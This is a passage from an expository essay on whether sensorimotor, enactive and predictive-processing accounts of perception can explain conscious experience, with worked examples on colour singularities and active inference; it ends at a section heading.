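# Can action-oriented accounts of perception and cognition explain conscious experience?

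## What is the action-oriented view, and what would it have to explain?

The action-oriented view is a family of accounts in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. On these accounts, an organism's actions shape or partly make up its perception and thought, as well as resulting from them. Several proponents have hoped that action can also explain conscious experience, that is, what it is like to see a colour, hear a bell or feel a pain. How far they can succeed is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on what exactly needs explaining.

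When a person squeezes a kitchen sponge and feels that it is soft, the older picture explains the feeling as part of a one-way sequence. The sponge presses on the skin, receptors in the fingertips send signals to the brain, the brain builds an inner model of a soft object, and activity in that model produces the feeling. After that, the brain decides what the hand should do next. The philosopher Susan Hurley named this the Input-Output Picture in 1998. Its defenders agree that squeezing matters, but only as a way of getting information. Hurley describes their view as holding that "changes in output are merely a means to changes in input", in a passage quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015). On this view, if a machine pushed the sponge against a still hand and produced exactly the same signals, the person should feel the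 same thing.

O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, argue that to feel a sponge's softness is to know, in a practical and wordless way, how the sensations from the fingers would change as one handled it, since a soft thing gives way when pressed. They deny that the feeling of softness comes from a softness detector in the fingertips or from any intrinsic quality of a brain process.

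Their dissatisfaction with the older picture goes back to *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001). Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity, such as neurons firing in a common rhythm, that always accompanied a conscious experience. One could still ask why that rhythm should produce experience when rhythms elsewhere in nature do not, and why it should produce this experience rather than another. Answering the second question might leave the first unanswered.

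### Where the idea came from

Theories that tie seeing to moving date back to 1709, when George Berkeley argued that sight by itself gives only a flat spread of light and colour, and that things look distant because the viewer has learned which feelings of touch to expect after moving towards them. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz traced even left, right, up and down in the visual field to the impulse to turn the eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that most action-based theories since Berkeley have had this fairly narrow aim of explaining how vision comes to present things in space.

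In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that the moving body underlies all of conscious life. Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, explains the idea with a teacup. Someone reaching for the cup picks it out by where it lies in relation to their hands, not by its position on an objective map of the room, and grasps it in a way that suits drinking. The American psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the possibilities for action that an object offers to a creature with the right body and skills. A cup, for example, affords grasping to an animal with hands.

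Gibson did not make action a part of perception, though. In his theory, a moving animal picks up patterns already present in the light, and it doesn't matter whether the animal moves itself or is carried. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, stresses this point because readers often confuse Gibson's view with that of O'Regan and Noë, who place the relevant patterns in the loop between movement and sensation.

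The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch drew on Merleau-Ponty and Buddhist philosophy for *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* credits the book with the term "enaction" and with the first contemporary statement of the position. The central idea is that mind and world take shape together, rather than the mind copying a ready-made world. As an organism interacts with its surroundings over time, it brings forth a domain of things that matter to it.

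Two decades later the theme had spread well beyond philosophy. In *Where's the action?* (2013), Engel, Maye and colleagues announced a "pragmatic turn" in cognitive science, from theories centred on inner representations to theories centred on action. Researchers met in Frankfurt in 2014 for an Ernst Strüngmann Forum on the subject, which led to the volume *The pragmatic turn* (2016), edited by Engel, Friston and Kragic.

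### Three theories, and what each counts as action

Most of the argument about consciousness concerns three theories, whose supporters do not all mean the same thing by "action".

In the sensorimotor theory of O'Regan and Noë, perceiving is skilled exploration. The skill is a practical command, or "mastery", of sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways in which sensory stimulation changes as the perceiver moves. Action sometimes means overt movement of the eyes, head and hands, and sometimes the capacity for such movement. O'Regan and colleagues write that sensation consists in exercising an exploratory skill, but also that feeling softness consists in being aware that one can exercise such a skill. Someone whose hand rests still on a sponge is barely exercising the skill, but could squeeze at any moment.

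Predictive processing is the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in its predictions. In the version called active inference, the brain also selects actions by inference, favouring those it expects to reduce error and uncertainty. Action therefore includes reaching and looking, covert shifts of attention, which move no muscles, and the regulation of heartbeat and breathing.

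On the enactive approach, mind arises in the activity by which an organism maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. Thompson lists three intertwined kinds of bodily activity: self-regulation, sensorimotor coupling with the world, and interaction with other people. Squeezing a sponge is an example of sensorimotor coupling. Self-regulation, which is evident in whether an organism is awake or asleep, hungry or full, continues even when the organism isn't exploring anything.

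It matters which of these a theorist has in mind. Someone lying motionless in the dark makes no overt exploratory movements, but is still able to move, can shift attention from a ticking clock to an itch, and continues to regulate temperature and blood pressure. Such a person still has experiences, which is a serious problem for theorists who require overt movement from moment to moment, but not for the others.

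### What needs explaining

"Consciousness" has several meanings. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, and "experience" is a shorter word for this kind of consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes it from access consciousness, in which a person can use information about something to judge, decide and speak. The person with the sponge has access to its softness if they can say "this is soft" or choose the sponge over a scouring pad. Access seems open to ordinary scientific explanation because it can be described as a function that some mechanism performs. It is much less clear how to explain what the softness feels like.

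Being conscious at all, as people are when awake or dreaming but not under deep anaesthesia, also differs from being conscious of a particular thing. O'Regan's *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* gives the example of a person who washes dishes with a sponge while chatting to a friend. The person is plainly conscious, but O'Regan holds that they are not conscious of the sponge's softness at that moment, because their attention is elsewhere. Someone else might reply that the person faintly experiences the softness all along and lacks only access to it. Both could agree about everything the person does and reports.

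The hard problem, a phrase the philosopher David Chalmers made standard, is to explain why any physical process should come with experience. O'Regan also includes the question of why certain brain circuits should produce a feel of red rather than green or the flavour of onion. Both versions reflect what the philosopher Joseph Levine called the explanatory gap, which is that no description of nerve cells, however complete, seems to explain what an experience is like.

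A theory of experience therefore has several jobs, and it could do some of them well and others badly.

Sensorimotor theorists first tried to explain why experiences resemble and differ from one another as they do. Seeing red is very unlike hearing a sound, and within vision red is closer to pink than to black. One neural explanation is that red and pink light stimulate the eye's receptors in similar proportions. O'Regan and Noë object that nobody has explained why similar neural processes should produce similar experiences; if neural activity is a code, the meaning of the code still needs an explanation. These similarities and differences, together with spatial layout and point of view, form the structure of experience. The phenomenal character of an experience is what that particular experience is like, such as the redness of red.

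The view would also have to explain presence. Feeling a terrible pain differs from imagining one, even in detail. Hume wrote that sensations have greater "force" and "vivacity", and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, described things as given "in the flesh". Presence also seems to come in degrees. An object in full view has the most, the hidden part of a half-covered object has some, and an object we only know to be in the next room has none.

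An action-oriented account would also have to explain selfhood. A person who picks up a cup of hot tea attends to the cup, but also feels the heat in their fingers without attending to the fingers. Thompson argues that a scientific account must cover the body both as a thing that one can look at and touch and as the subject that looks and touches. When one hand feels the other, the hands can switch roles from moment to moment.

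The last thing to explain is the existence of experience, the fact that there is anything it is like to be the person with the sponge. This is different from presence, though the two are easy to confuse. When O'Regan and colleagues ask why sensations have a sensory quality "at all", they are asking why a felt pain differs from a thought about pain. They say they are measuring how sensory a mental state is, and that thoughts, which score low, may still be conscious. An account of presence could therefore be correct without explaining why either the pain or the thought is conscious.

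### Three strengths of claim

"Action matters to experience" can mean at least three things:

- The causal claim: action shapes experience, as one of its causes.
- The character claim: action, or mastery, is part of what gives an experience its particular character.
- The existence claim: action, or mastery, is part of what it is for there to be an experience at all.

The character claim and the existence claim are constitutive claims, meaning that they treat action as part of the experience. On the causal claim, action only helps to bring the experience about, as opening the curtains helps a person see the garden but is not part of the seeing. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) holds that perceiving is a way of acting. His example is a blind person who taps a way around a cluttered space and perceives it by touch, bit by bit, through skilful probing. In *Hurley's Transcendental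 Enactivism*, Dave Ward finds the same division between Hurley's arguments that sensory input and motor output affect each other causally and the arguments that perception and agency depend on each other essentially.

The character claim also does not imply the existence claim, just as a score determines which melody an orchestra plays but does not make anyone play. Someone could also accept the existence claim without the character claim, by holding that bodily self-maintenance makes a creature conscious but that the wiring of the visual system explains the difference between seeing red and seeing green.

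Nobody disputes the weakest form of the causal claim, since turning one's head changes what one sees. The claim becomes more interesting when the stimulus stays the same and only the action, or the attempt at action, differs. Helmholtz relied on the case of people with paralysed eyes. When they try to look to one side, the whole scene seems to shift that way, although the image on the retina has not moved. More recently, Wexler and van Boxtel found that people judge depth and shape differently when their own movement changes the view than when they passively receive the same change. Thompson takes this finding to confirm the sensorimotor theory, which holds that self-produced movement can alter what one perceives. The finding is evidence against the simplest Input-Output Picture. But a defender of the causal claim can easily accept it by treating the brain's signals about its own commands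 as further evidence about where things are.

The character claim needs evidence of a tighter connection. If mastery is part of what softness or redness is like, then a change in mastery should bring a matching change in character, and the character should not survive the loss of the mastery. This is why people who adapt to distorting goggles or learn to use devices that turn camera images into touch are of interest, as are the experiences of paralysed people and dreamers. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because the data would be the same if mastery always caused the character without being part of it. The argument then has to be about which account makes the match intelligible. O'Regan and colleagues say that one can always imagine a given brain process accompanying hardness when it in fact accompanies softness, but one cannot imagine pressing something, finding that it yields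 as soft things do, and feeling it as hard. This is persuasive for the feel of a sponge, but seeing colours and smelling things involve nothing obviously like squeezing, and O'Regan calls it a "wager" that the same treatment will cover every sensation.

The existence claim is the hardest to test by experiment. A clear case of experience without the relevant kind of action would refute it, but finding action without experience would refute only the view that action is enough. O'Regan observes that thermostats and missile guidance systems also engage in sensorimotor interactions and surely feel nothing, and concludes that experience also requires a form of cognitive access. But researchers have no agreed way to check whether a thermostat, a frog or a newborn baby has experiences. With adults they mostly rely on what people say and do, and a report shows directly only that the speaker had access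 to something. Whether people can experience more than they have access to is itself disputed.

The forum in Frankfurt included a working group on consciousness. In the group's chapter in the 2016 volume, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and eleven others saw promise in action-oriented ideas for understanding how experience is structured, including the experience of being a self, but they did not conclude that action explains why there is any experience at all.

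## How does the sensorimotor theory explain what perceiving is like?

In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed that a sensation is visual because its signals travel along the nerves of sight, and auditory because they travel along the nerves of hearing. Modern versions of the idea add the brain areas where those nerves end. O'Regan and Noë developed the sensorimotor theory partly as an alternative. They raise the same objection here as they do against neural rhythms. Signals from the eye and the ear do arrive in different regions, but that does not explain why activity in one region should feel like seeing and activity in the other like hearing. If the regions also use different chemical transmitters or perform different calculations, we still need to explain why those differences should produce different experiences.

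O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can still work out which display belongs to which camera, and which button to which motor, by pressing buttons and watching how the displays change. The brain faces a similar problem, because nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. However, impulses from the eye and the ear change in different ways when the body moves. O'Regan and Noë hold that these patterns of change make seeing different from hearing. Similarly, riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the rider does different things and gets different results, and people don't suppose that a special inner essence is needed to explain the difference.

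### Eyes, objects and straight lines

Some sensorimotor contingencies depend on the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the image slides across the retina at the back of the eye and changes shape. It vanishes during a blink and expands as the body moves forward. Blinking has no effect on sound, but turning the head changes the difference between when a sound reaches each ear, and walking towards a bell makes it sound louder without changing its pitch.

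Other contingencies depend on the object. A coin seen face-on has a round outline, which narrows to an ellipse as the coin tilts. Sighted people hardly notice this, but Helmholtz described a patient, blind from birth with cataracts, who was surprised after gaining sight that a coin could change its shape so drastically. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract the laws behind it. A person can also feel the coin's roundness by closing a hand around it, but the laws are different because touch doesn't depend on viewpoint or lighting. So an experience of seeing something round involves both the contingencies of the sense organ, which make it visual, and those of the object, which make it an experience of something round.

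Their best worked example is a straight line. Suppose someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line, whose image falls along a great circle of the retina. When the person looks up, the image falls on other receptors and would be curved on a flattened map of the retina. The pattern in the visual cortex changes even more, because the cortex devotes much more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges. The activity changes from a fat strip that tapers at both ends to a thin banana shape. The line still looks straight, so anyone who thinks the brain works out shapes from this pattern needs to add a mechanism that corrects for the distortion.

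O'Regan and Noë's account does not use the correction. If the eye moves along the line instead, the line's image stays on the same receptors, provided the line is long enough to count as endless. If R is the set of stimulated receptors, the resulting brain activity is c(R), where c is whatever code the nervous system uses.

- When the eye moves along the line, R stays the same, so c(R) stays the same, whatever c is.
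- When the eye moves off the line, R becomes a different set, R′. As long as the code gives different sets different patterns, c(R′) differs from c(R).

Both statements would remain true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, the retina were corrugated or the eye had a very poor lens. A brain could therefore tell that a line is straight without first decoding an inner picture of it.

A viewer cannot tell a straight rod from a hoop seen edge-on just by turning their eye, because both cast the same kind of image. They would have to move their head. More importantly, some neural process still has to compare the patterns and register which way the eye moved, so a defender of the causal claim can accept all the geometry and treat movement as a source of evidence about the line. But O'Regan and Noë need the character claim, that seeing the line as straight consists in being tuned to this relation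 between movement and change.

### The colour model

Colours also have contingencies, although they seem less promising for the theory because a person can see that a wall is red without doing anything to it. Pigment and colour receptors are unevenly spread across the retina, so the signal from a red patch changes in a way characteristic of red as the eye moves over it. A sheet of coloured paper also reflects more bluish skylight, yellowish sunlight or reddish lamplight depending on how one holds it. *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities* (Philipona and O'Regan, 2006) describes mathematically how the light from a surface changes with the light that falls on it.

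The human eye has three types of cone, the receptors for colour, so its response to any light is a list of three numbers. Let u be the response the eye would give to the light falling on a surface, and v its response to the light the surface reflects. Philipona and O'Regan found that for nearly any surface in natural light

v = Au,

where A is a 3×3 matrix (a grid of nine numbers) that belongs to the surface and stays the same as the lighting changes.

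This is surprising, since two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same u, and a surface might reflect them differently. It works because natural light is nearly always a mixture of the same three basic spectra in different amounts. If w lists the three amounts, then u = Mw, where M depends on the eye and the basic spectra, and v = Nw, where N depends on the surface as well. If M has an inverse, then w = M⁻¹u, so v = NM⁻¹u, and the surface's matrix A is NM⁻¹. With real daylight, the matrix leaves no more than about 1.5 per cent of the variation unexplained.

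The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals along certain directions. A grey surface dims everything equally, so its three eigenvalues are the same. If one eigenvalue is close to zero, v can vary only within a plane however the lighting changes. If two are close to zero, v can vary only along a line. Mathematically, such surfaces are nearly "singular". To measure how close a surface is to being singular, Philipona and O'Regan ordered the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and took the larger of the ratios λ₁/λ₂ and λ₂/λ₃. For example, using invented numbers, a pale surface with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would score about 1.1, and one with eigenvalues 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02 would score 25.

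They then compared the scores with the World Color Survey, in which speakers from 110 non-industrialised societies had picked the best examples of their colour words from a set of standard chips. The most popular choices, or focal colours, cluster around red, yellow, green and blue, as do the highest scores. These are also roughly the "unique hues", which look pure, unlike orange. Since light from a singular surface varies in fewer ways as the lighting changes, it might serve as an anchor for recognising colours. This would explain why people in very different cultures single out the same few colours, a pattern that no known mechanism in the visual system explains.

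Johnson and Wright objected in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan* that the index was mathematically and empirically faulty, that the empirical meaning of the analysis was unclear, and that the comparison with the survey lacked a proper quantitative test. Philipona and O'Regan answered in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that their critics had misunderstood the paper's purpose and some elementary mathematics.

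Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) later ran a quantitative test in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*. Across 320 coloured chips, the index correlated with people's choices at r = 0.64, accounting for 41 per cent of the variation. The match held under a wide range of lights, and also when they replaced the human cones in the calculation with invented receptors of very different kinds, as long as these covered the whole visible spectrum.

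Changing the surfaces weakened the correlation much more. The original chips were the most saturated available, and some hues come in much more vivid versions than others. When Witzel and colleagues capped the saturation to make the chips more even, the correlation fell to 0.15. Vivid chips tend to have high singularity scores, and people tend to choose them as good examples of a colour, so the match might be partly a by-product of the chips. But a correlation of 0.54 remains after a statistical correction for saturation, so it isn't entirely a by-product. Witzel and colleagues also point out that the test with duller chips may be unfair, because the survey's participants had chosen among vivid ones, and hardly anyone would pick a dull red as the best red. However, Witzel et al. (2019), in *Red yellow green and blue are not particularly colorful*, found that the choices people make across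 very different languages are strongly related to how saturation varies in the set of chips.

Even if the match is real, it explains why some colours stand out, not why red looks the way it does. Red, green and blue surfaces all confine the signal nearly to a line, so their high scores don't distinguish them, although their full matrices differ. The equation v = Au also has no term for movement. Witzel and colleagues bring movement in by observing that the light on an object usually changes quickly only when someone moves or tilts the object. This plausibly explains how people discover the regularity, but someone who sat still while a friend turned the object would discover it too.

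### Mastery and awareness

O'Regan and Noë require that a perceiver have mastery of the relevant contingencies, because a regularity in the light makes no difference to a creature that cannot use it. They illustrate this with a missile that homes in on an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system adjusts to these changes, while a broken one fails to make proper use of the image, even though its camera still registers it. Mastery is relative to a purpose, since a fairground ride built from the same machinery might be meant to lurch in ways that would count as failure in a missile.

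In people, mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface deforms as the eyes move across it, but people notice at once when the usual laws fail, as when new glasses make the world seem to distort with each turn of the head. To perceive, a person must also be using that mastery. They have learnt the contingencies of thousands of things, but what they see now depends on the ones that apply to what is in front of them.

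Since a missile presumably sees nothing, O'Regan and Noë also require cognitive access for visual awareness. A driver deep in conversation responds to the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and becomes aware of the red only by using it in thought, planning or speech. This awareness comes in degrees, so a driver who hasn't noticed the colour of a traffic light may still realise, because it is red, that they are going to be late.

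O'Regan and Noë think the two kinds of contingency, together with awareness, explain almost everything about what seeing is like. But the awareness condition is a condition on access, so it leaves open whether the driver faintly experiences the red all along.

### Bodiliness and grabbiness

So far the theory covers only how sensations compare with one another. To explain why seeing red has a presence that thinking about red lacks, O'Regan and colleagues added two properties in 2005, corporality and alerting capacity, which they had earlier called bodiliness and grabbiness.

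O'Regan and colleagues propose that a state feels sensory to the extent that it has two properties, bodiliness and grabbiness. Bodiliness is the extent to which activity in a neural channel depends systematically on movements of the body. The signal from the eyes has high bodiliness because the slightest movement changes it. Grabbiness is the extent to which a channel can automatically capture a person's attention. For example, a sudden bang makes people turn round and interrupts their thoughts.

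| State | Bodiliness | Grabbiness | Sensory feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing, touching | High | High | Full |
| Pain | Moderate | Very high | Full |
| Sensing balance or the position of one's limbs | High | None | None |
| Feeling rich | Limited | Little | Slight |
| Thinking and remembering | None | None | None |

On this account, thoughts have no feel because turning one's head doesn't change them and nothing alerts a person when a remembered fact stops being true. A nagging worry may grab someone's attention, but it still lacks bodiliness. The account would also explain why a headache seems to be somewhere vaguely inside, since pressing on the head or moving it changes the pain only a little. It also suggests why people find experiences hard to put into words. Seeing red involves a practical skill, and people who can tie their shoelaces usually can't say exactly how they do it.

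Some of the entries are open to dispute. O'Regan and colleagues say people know where their limbs are without having a sensory experience of it, but many people would say they can feel a raised arm with their eyes shut. They also say signals from the balance organs disturb thought only indirectly, for instance when a person falls over. Vertigo seems to be a counterexample, because it is very hard to ignore and has a very definite feel. One could defend the principle by replying that vertigo grabs attention and so belongs higher on the scale, but then the original entry would be wrong. Settling such cases would require measuring the two properties independently of how the state feels. O'Regan and colleagues say this is possible, but they placed the examples by argument, not measurement.

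The 2005 paper also changes the theory's requirements for perceiving. In 2001 a perceiver had to be exploring the environment and exercising mastery of its laws. Dreamers do neither, although their dreams can seem entirely real. O'Regan and colleagues reply that a sensation requires only the implicit knowledge that one's input has bodiliness and grabbiness, and that a dreamer wrongly takes this to be so. A person can therefore have a sensation without acting or receiving any input. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it now uses knowledge about action to explain much of what it previously explained by action itself.

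Noë has taken the theory in a different direction from O'Regan, who looks for measurable properties of sensory channels that could explain why sensations have a feel. In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë is more interested in how experience puts a person in touch with the world. A tilted plate looks elliptical from where we are sitting, yet we can see that it is round. Noë explains this by saying that we understand, in a practical way, how its apparent shape would change if we moved. Noë regards this sensorimotor understanding as close to the understanding involved in having concepts, whereas O'Regan treats conceptual thought as something added to a sensorimotor skill. Noë also states the connection between perception and action more strongly. *Perceptual engagement* (Degenaar, 2012) quotes the opening of Noë's book, which describes perception as "something we do", and warns that such remarks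 can easily be read as reducing perception to action. Degenaar defends a sensorimotor account of the character of experience, but insists that depending on action is different from being made of it, and that engaging with the world in the relevant way requires no overt movement.

### Four things "contingency" can mean

Before asking what mastery is, one might ask what exactly a perceiver masters. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argue that sensorimotor theorists have used the word "contingency" for several different things. They describe a creature and its surroundings as a loop. The state of the environment affects the sensors, s; the sensors affect the creature's internal state, a; the internal state drives the motor signals, m; and these move the body, which changes what reaches the sensors. Within this loop they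 distinguish four kinds of regularity:

- The *sensorimotor environment* is the set of all the ways in which sensation would change with movement, whatever the creature actually does. To find it, one cuts the link from a to m, varies m freely and records s. Where possible, one can express it locally as the partial derivative ∂s/∂m.
- The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths the creature actually takes once the link is back in place, so that its internal state and its sensations guide its movements. The corresponding local measure is the total derivative ds/dm.
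- A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps the creature to do something, such as telling one object from another.
- A *sensorimotor strategy* is a way of organising coordinations that one can judge as better or worse, for example as more efficient.

With a sponge, the environment includes every way fingers of a certain kind could touch it and what each touch would feel like. The habitat is how a particular person tends to handle sponges. Pressing and easing off in a rhythm that reveals the softness would be a coordination, and preferring a slow squeeze to a quick prod because the squeeze works better would be part of a strategy.

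Some contingencies exist only when a creature acts in the right way. In an experiment by Lenay and colleagues, people wore a single light sensor on the hand, which triggered a vibration whenever it pointed at a lamp. They could judge the lamp's distance only by sweeping the arm along an arc while keeping the sensor aimed at the lamp. The information about distance lies in how the angles of the shoulder and elbow have to change together, not in any single movement.

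Most of the standard examples, including the straight line, concern only the sensorimotor environment. Two creatures with the same bodies in the same place share that environment even if one is more skilled, so any difference in mastery between them must lie in one of the other three. A theorist who says that mastery shapes experience needs to specify which one, since an experiment that changes a person's habits of looking may leave their sensorimotor environment unchanged.

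### Does mastery involve knowledge?

O'Regan and Noë introduced their theory as an alternative to the idea that seeing depends on building a representation of the world in the head. But they also wrote that exploration is "mediated by knowledge" of sensorimotor contingencies. Hutto (2005) argues in *Knowing what?* that this phrase reintroduces the idea they had rejected.

Hutto relies on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. Ryle argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules, because one would have to know how to apply each rule, and if that meant consulting another rule, the process would never end. O'Regan and Noë say they mean know-how, but Hutto points out that they often describe knowledge that something is the case, as when they write that the brain "judges", "assumes" and "concludes". They also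 say that seeing a stationary object consists in knowing that, if one moved one's eyes to the left, the object would shift in a certain direction on the retina. Most people don't know this. Hutto tries restating the claim in terms of knowing how, but it is no more believable, because people don't have a skill of moving images around on their retinas.

Hutto also rejects the sensorimotor theorists' comparison of seeing to tying shoelaces. People learn to tie their laces and can show a child how, but they do not learn to see by training and cannot demonstrate how they do it. Seeing is more like breathing. Lungs work well or badly, but nobody credits them with know-how, just as nobody thinks a falling rock has mastered the law of gravity. The laws of sensorimotor contingency might likewise describe what perceptual systems do without those systems using them.

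Hutto then raises a dilemma about people whose mastery is incomplete. If seeing consists in having the right practical expectations, people should stop seeing when their expectations turn out wrong, yet what they see often surprises them. If instead each degree and kind of mastery goes with a somewhat different experience, then being skilful has no special connection with having experiences, and "mastery" merely redescribes the facts.

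Hutto's remedy is to remove the theory's references to knowledge and skill. On his version, seeing is an activity of exploring the world, and its character depends on how a creature's senses and body engage with things. The perceiver does not need to know these facts in any sense. Hutto calls this position radical enactivism and admits that hardly anyone would deny it when it is put so simply. Its supposed value is that it breaks people's habit of thinking of experiences as objects inside the head.

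In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar accept that "mediating" knowledge suggests an intermediate representation, but they try to keep more of the original theory than Hutto does. They replace knowledge with attunement, an organism's sensitivity, acquired through a history of interactions, to how stimuli change with movement. Those interactions leave changes in the organism that affect what it does now, but the changes need not represent anything, just as a bird's wings suit it to moving through air without representing the air.

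This reply gives learning a role that Hutto's shortened version leaves out, and it suggests an answer to the dilemma. When people first put on glasses that invert the image, they still see, but the scene seems to move whenever they turn their heads. Failed attunement apparently makes experience strange without abolishing it. We would expect this if the character claim were true, but it doesn't support the existence claim. *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness* (Silverman, 2017) is a later attempt to explain in sensorimotor terms why perceivers are conscious at all.

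The comparison with wings is less convincing. Wings suit a bird to air in general, whereas someone reaching for a cup is prepared for particular changes that haven't happened yet, and can be wrong about them, as when the cup turns out to be a flat picture. Many cognitive scientists would call an internal state a representation if it stands in for something absent, guides behaviour and can be mistaken. Myin and Degenaar can answer that past training and present response are enough to describe the whole episode, without attributing content to the state. Buhrmann and colleagues' equations fit either description, since they include an internal state but leave open whether it represents anything. A theorist who has no objection to inner models can take the simpler option of saying that mastery is a model of how sensation depends on movement, which the brain uses to predict what will come next.

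## How does predictive processing link action to conscious content?

Predictive processing treats perception as a kind of inference. Sensory signals are noisy and could have many causes, so the brain has to infer the most likely one, as Helmholtz argued. It does this with a generative model, which relates possible causes to the signals they would produce. Some of those causes are the organism's own movements, so the model can include the regularities that interested O'Regan and Noë, such as how the image of a tomato would change if the viewer leaned to the left.

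In most versions of the theory, the brain's model has many levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. When someone listens to a familiar song, a high level tracks slow changes, such as which verse the singer has reached, while lower levels track individual notes and rapid changes in pitch. If the singer holds a note longer than usual, the mismatch, or prediction error, travels upwards, and the higher levels adjust until the error shrinks. However, Marvan and Havlík point out in *Is predictive processing a theory of perceptual consciousness?* that many neurobiological models of perception do without prediction, and that some researchers see no sign of error signals in the data.

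How much each error counts also depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to a signal or prediction according to its estimated reliability. Suppose a person walking down a hallway expects a wall 60 centimetres away, but the visual signal indicates 50. If the expectation and the signal are equally precise, the best estimate is 55. In bright light, the signal might be four times as precise as the expectation, which moves the estimate to 52. In near darkness, the expectation might be four times as precise as the signal, which moves the estimate to 58. Many theorists identify attention with this adjustment of precision.

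### Revising the model or changing the world

An organism can reduce prediction error by revising its model or by acting to make the prediction come true. Organisms do both all the time, but some predictions barely change in response to evidence. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, gives the example of body temperature. An overheated animal keeps expecting its normal temperature and looks for shade, rather than simply coming to expect a higher one. Learning is slower and changes the model's standing assumptions about how causes relate to signals.

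Active inference describes all of this with two quantities. Variational free energy, F, applies to observations the organism already has:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and p is the generative model. The posterior belief q gives a probability to each possible state, and E_q means the average over those states, weighted by q. "Belief" is a technical word here, and a group of nerve cells could have one. The same quantity can be written as complexity minus accuracy:

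F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, p(s), the probability of each state before the observation. The second term, accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. An organism that maximized only accuracy would fit its beliefs to noise, and its model would predict later observations poorly. The lowest value F can reach is −ln p(o), which is large when the model makes the observation improbable.

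An organism choosing what to do next has no observations from the future, so it has to estimate what each policy, or possible course of action, would bring. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, divide this expected free energy into three parts:

- *Risk* is the difference between the observations a policy will probably bring and those the organism prefers, including a comfortable body temperature.
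- *Ambiguity* is how loosely observations depend on the state of the world. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces it.
- *Novelty* is how much the policy would teach the organism about its own model. It counts in a policy's favour, so it is subtracted.

An organism is more likely to choose a policy with lower expected free energy. Looking for food and looking for information therefore compete on a single scale. Given certain assumptions about the model, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) derives this rule for choosing policies from ordinary variational inference, which finds beliefs by lowering F. If that is right, choosing an action and perceiving an object are the same kind of process.

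### A tomato or a picture of one?

Suppose someone sees what could be a solid tomato or a very good flat picture of one, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If they move their head, they will seem to see a new side with probability 0.9 if the object is solid and 0.1 if it is flat.

At the start the viewer has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. If they move and a new side appears, the probability of "solid" becomes

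(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If no new side appears, the probability of "flat" becomes 0.9 instead. In both cases about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so moving has an expected information gain of about 0.53 bits. Staying still has an expected gain of zero, because a tomato and a picture of one look the same from the front.

Expected free energy gives the same answer if the viewer has no preference between seeing a new side and not seeing one, and already knows the probabilities, so that novelty plays no part. Moving has an ambiguity of 0.47 bits but no risk, because both outcomes are equally likely and equally preferred. Staying still has no ambiguity, but it has a risk of one bit because its outcome is certain while the preferences are evenly spread. Moving therefore has the lower total, again by 0.53 bits. Under the standard rule for turning these totals into probabilities,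 the viewer would move about 59 per cent of the time. A stiff neck would add to the risk of moving and could make staying still the more likely choice.

Now suppose they move and a new side appears. The table compares three beliefs they might then hold. Its figures are rounded and given in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of "solid" | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
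| 0.5 (no revision) | 0 | −1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

Revising the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers F from about 1.20 to 0.69, its lowest value here. Raising it further, to certainty, would fit the new observation better but increase complexity more than accuracy.

In this example, action determines which evidence arrives, and the viewer's estimate of what moving would reveal explains why they move. But once the new side is in view, the calculation would be the same if a friend had turned the tomato, provided the viewer knew about it. So the mathematics supports the causal claim that action shapes perception, but leaves open whether action is part of what seeing a tomato is like. It also leaves out experience, so a few lines of computer code could carry out every step above.

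### Experience as the best guess

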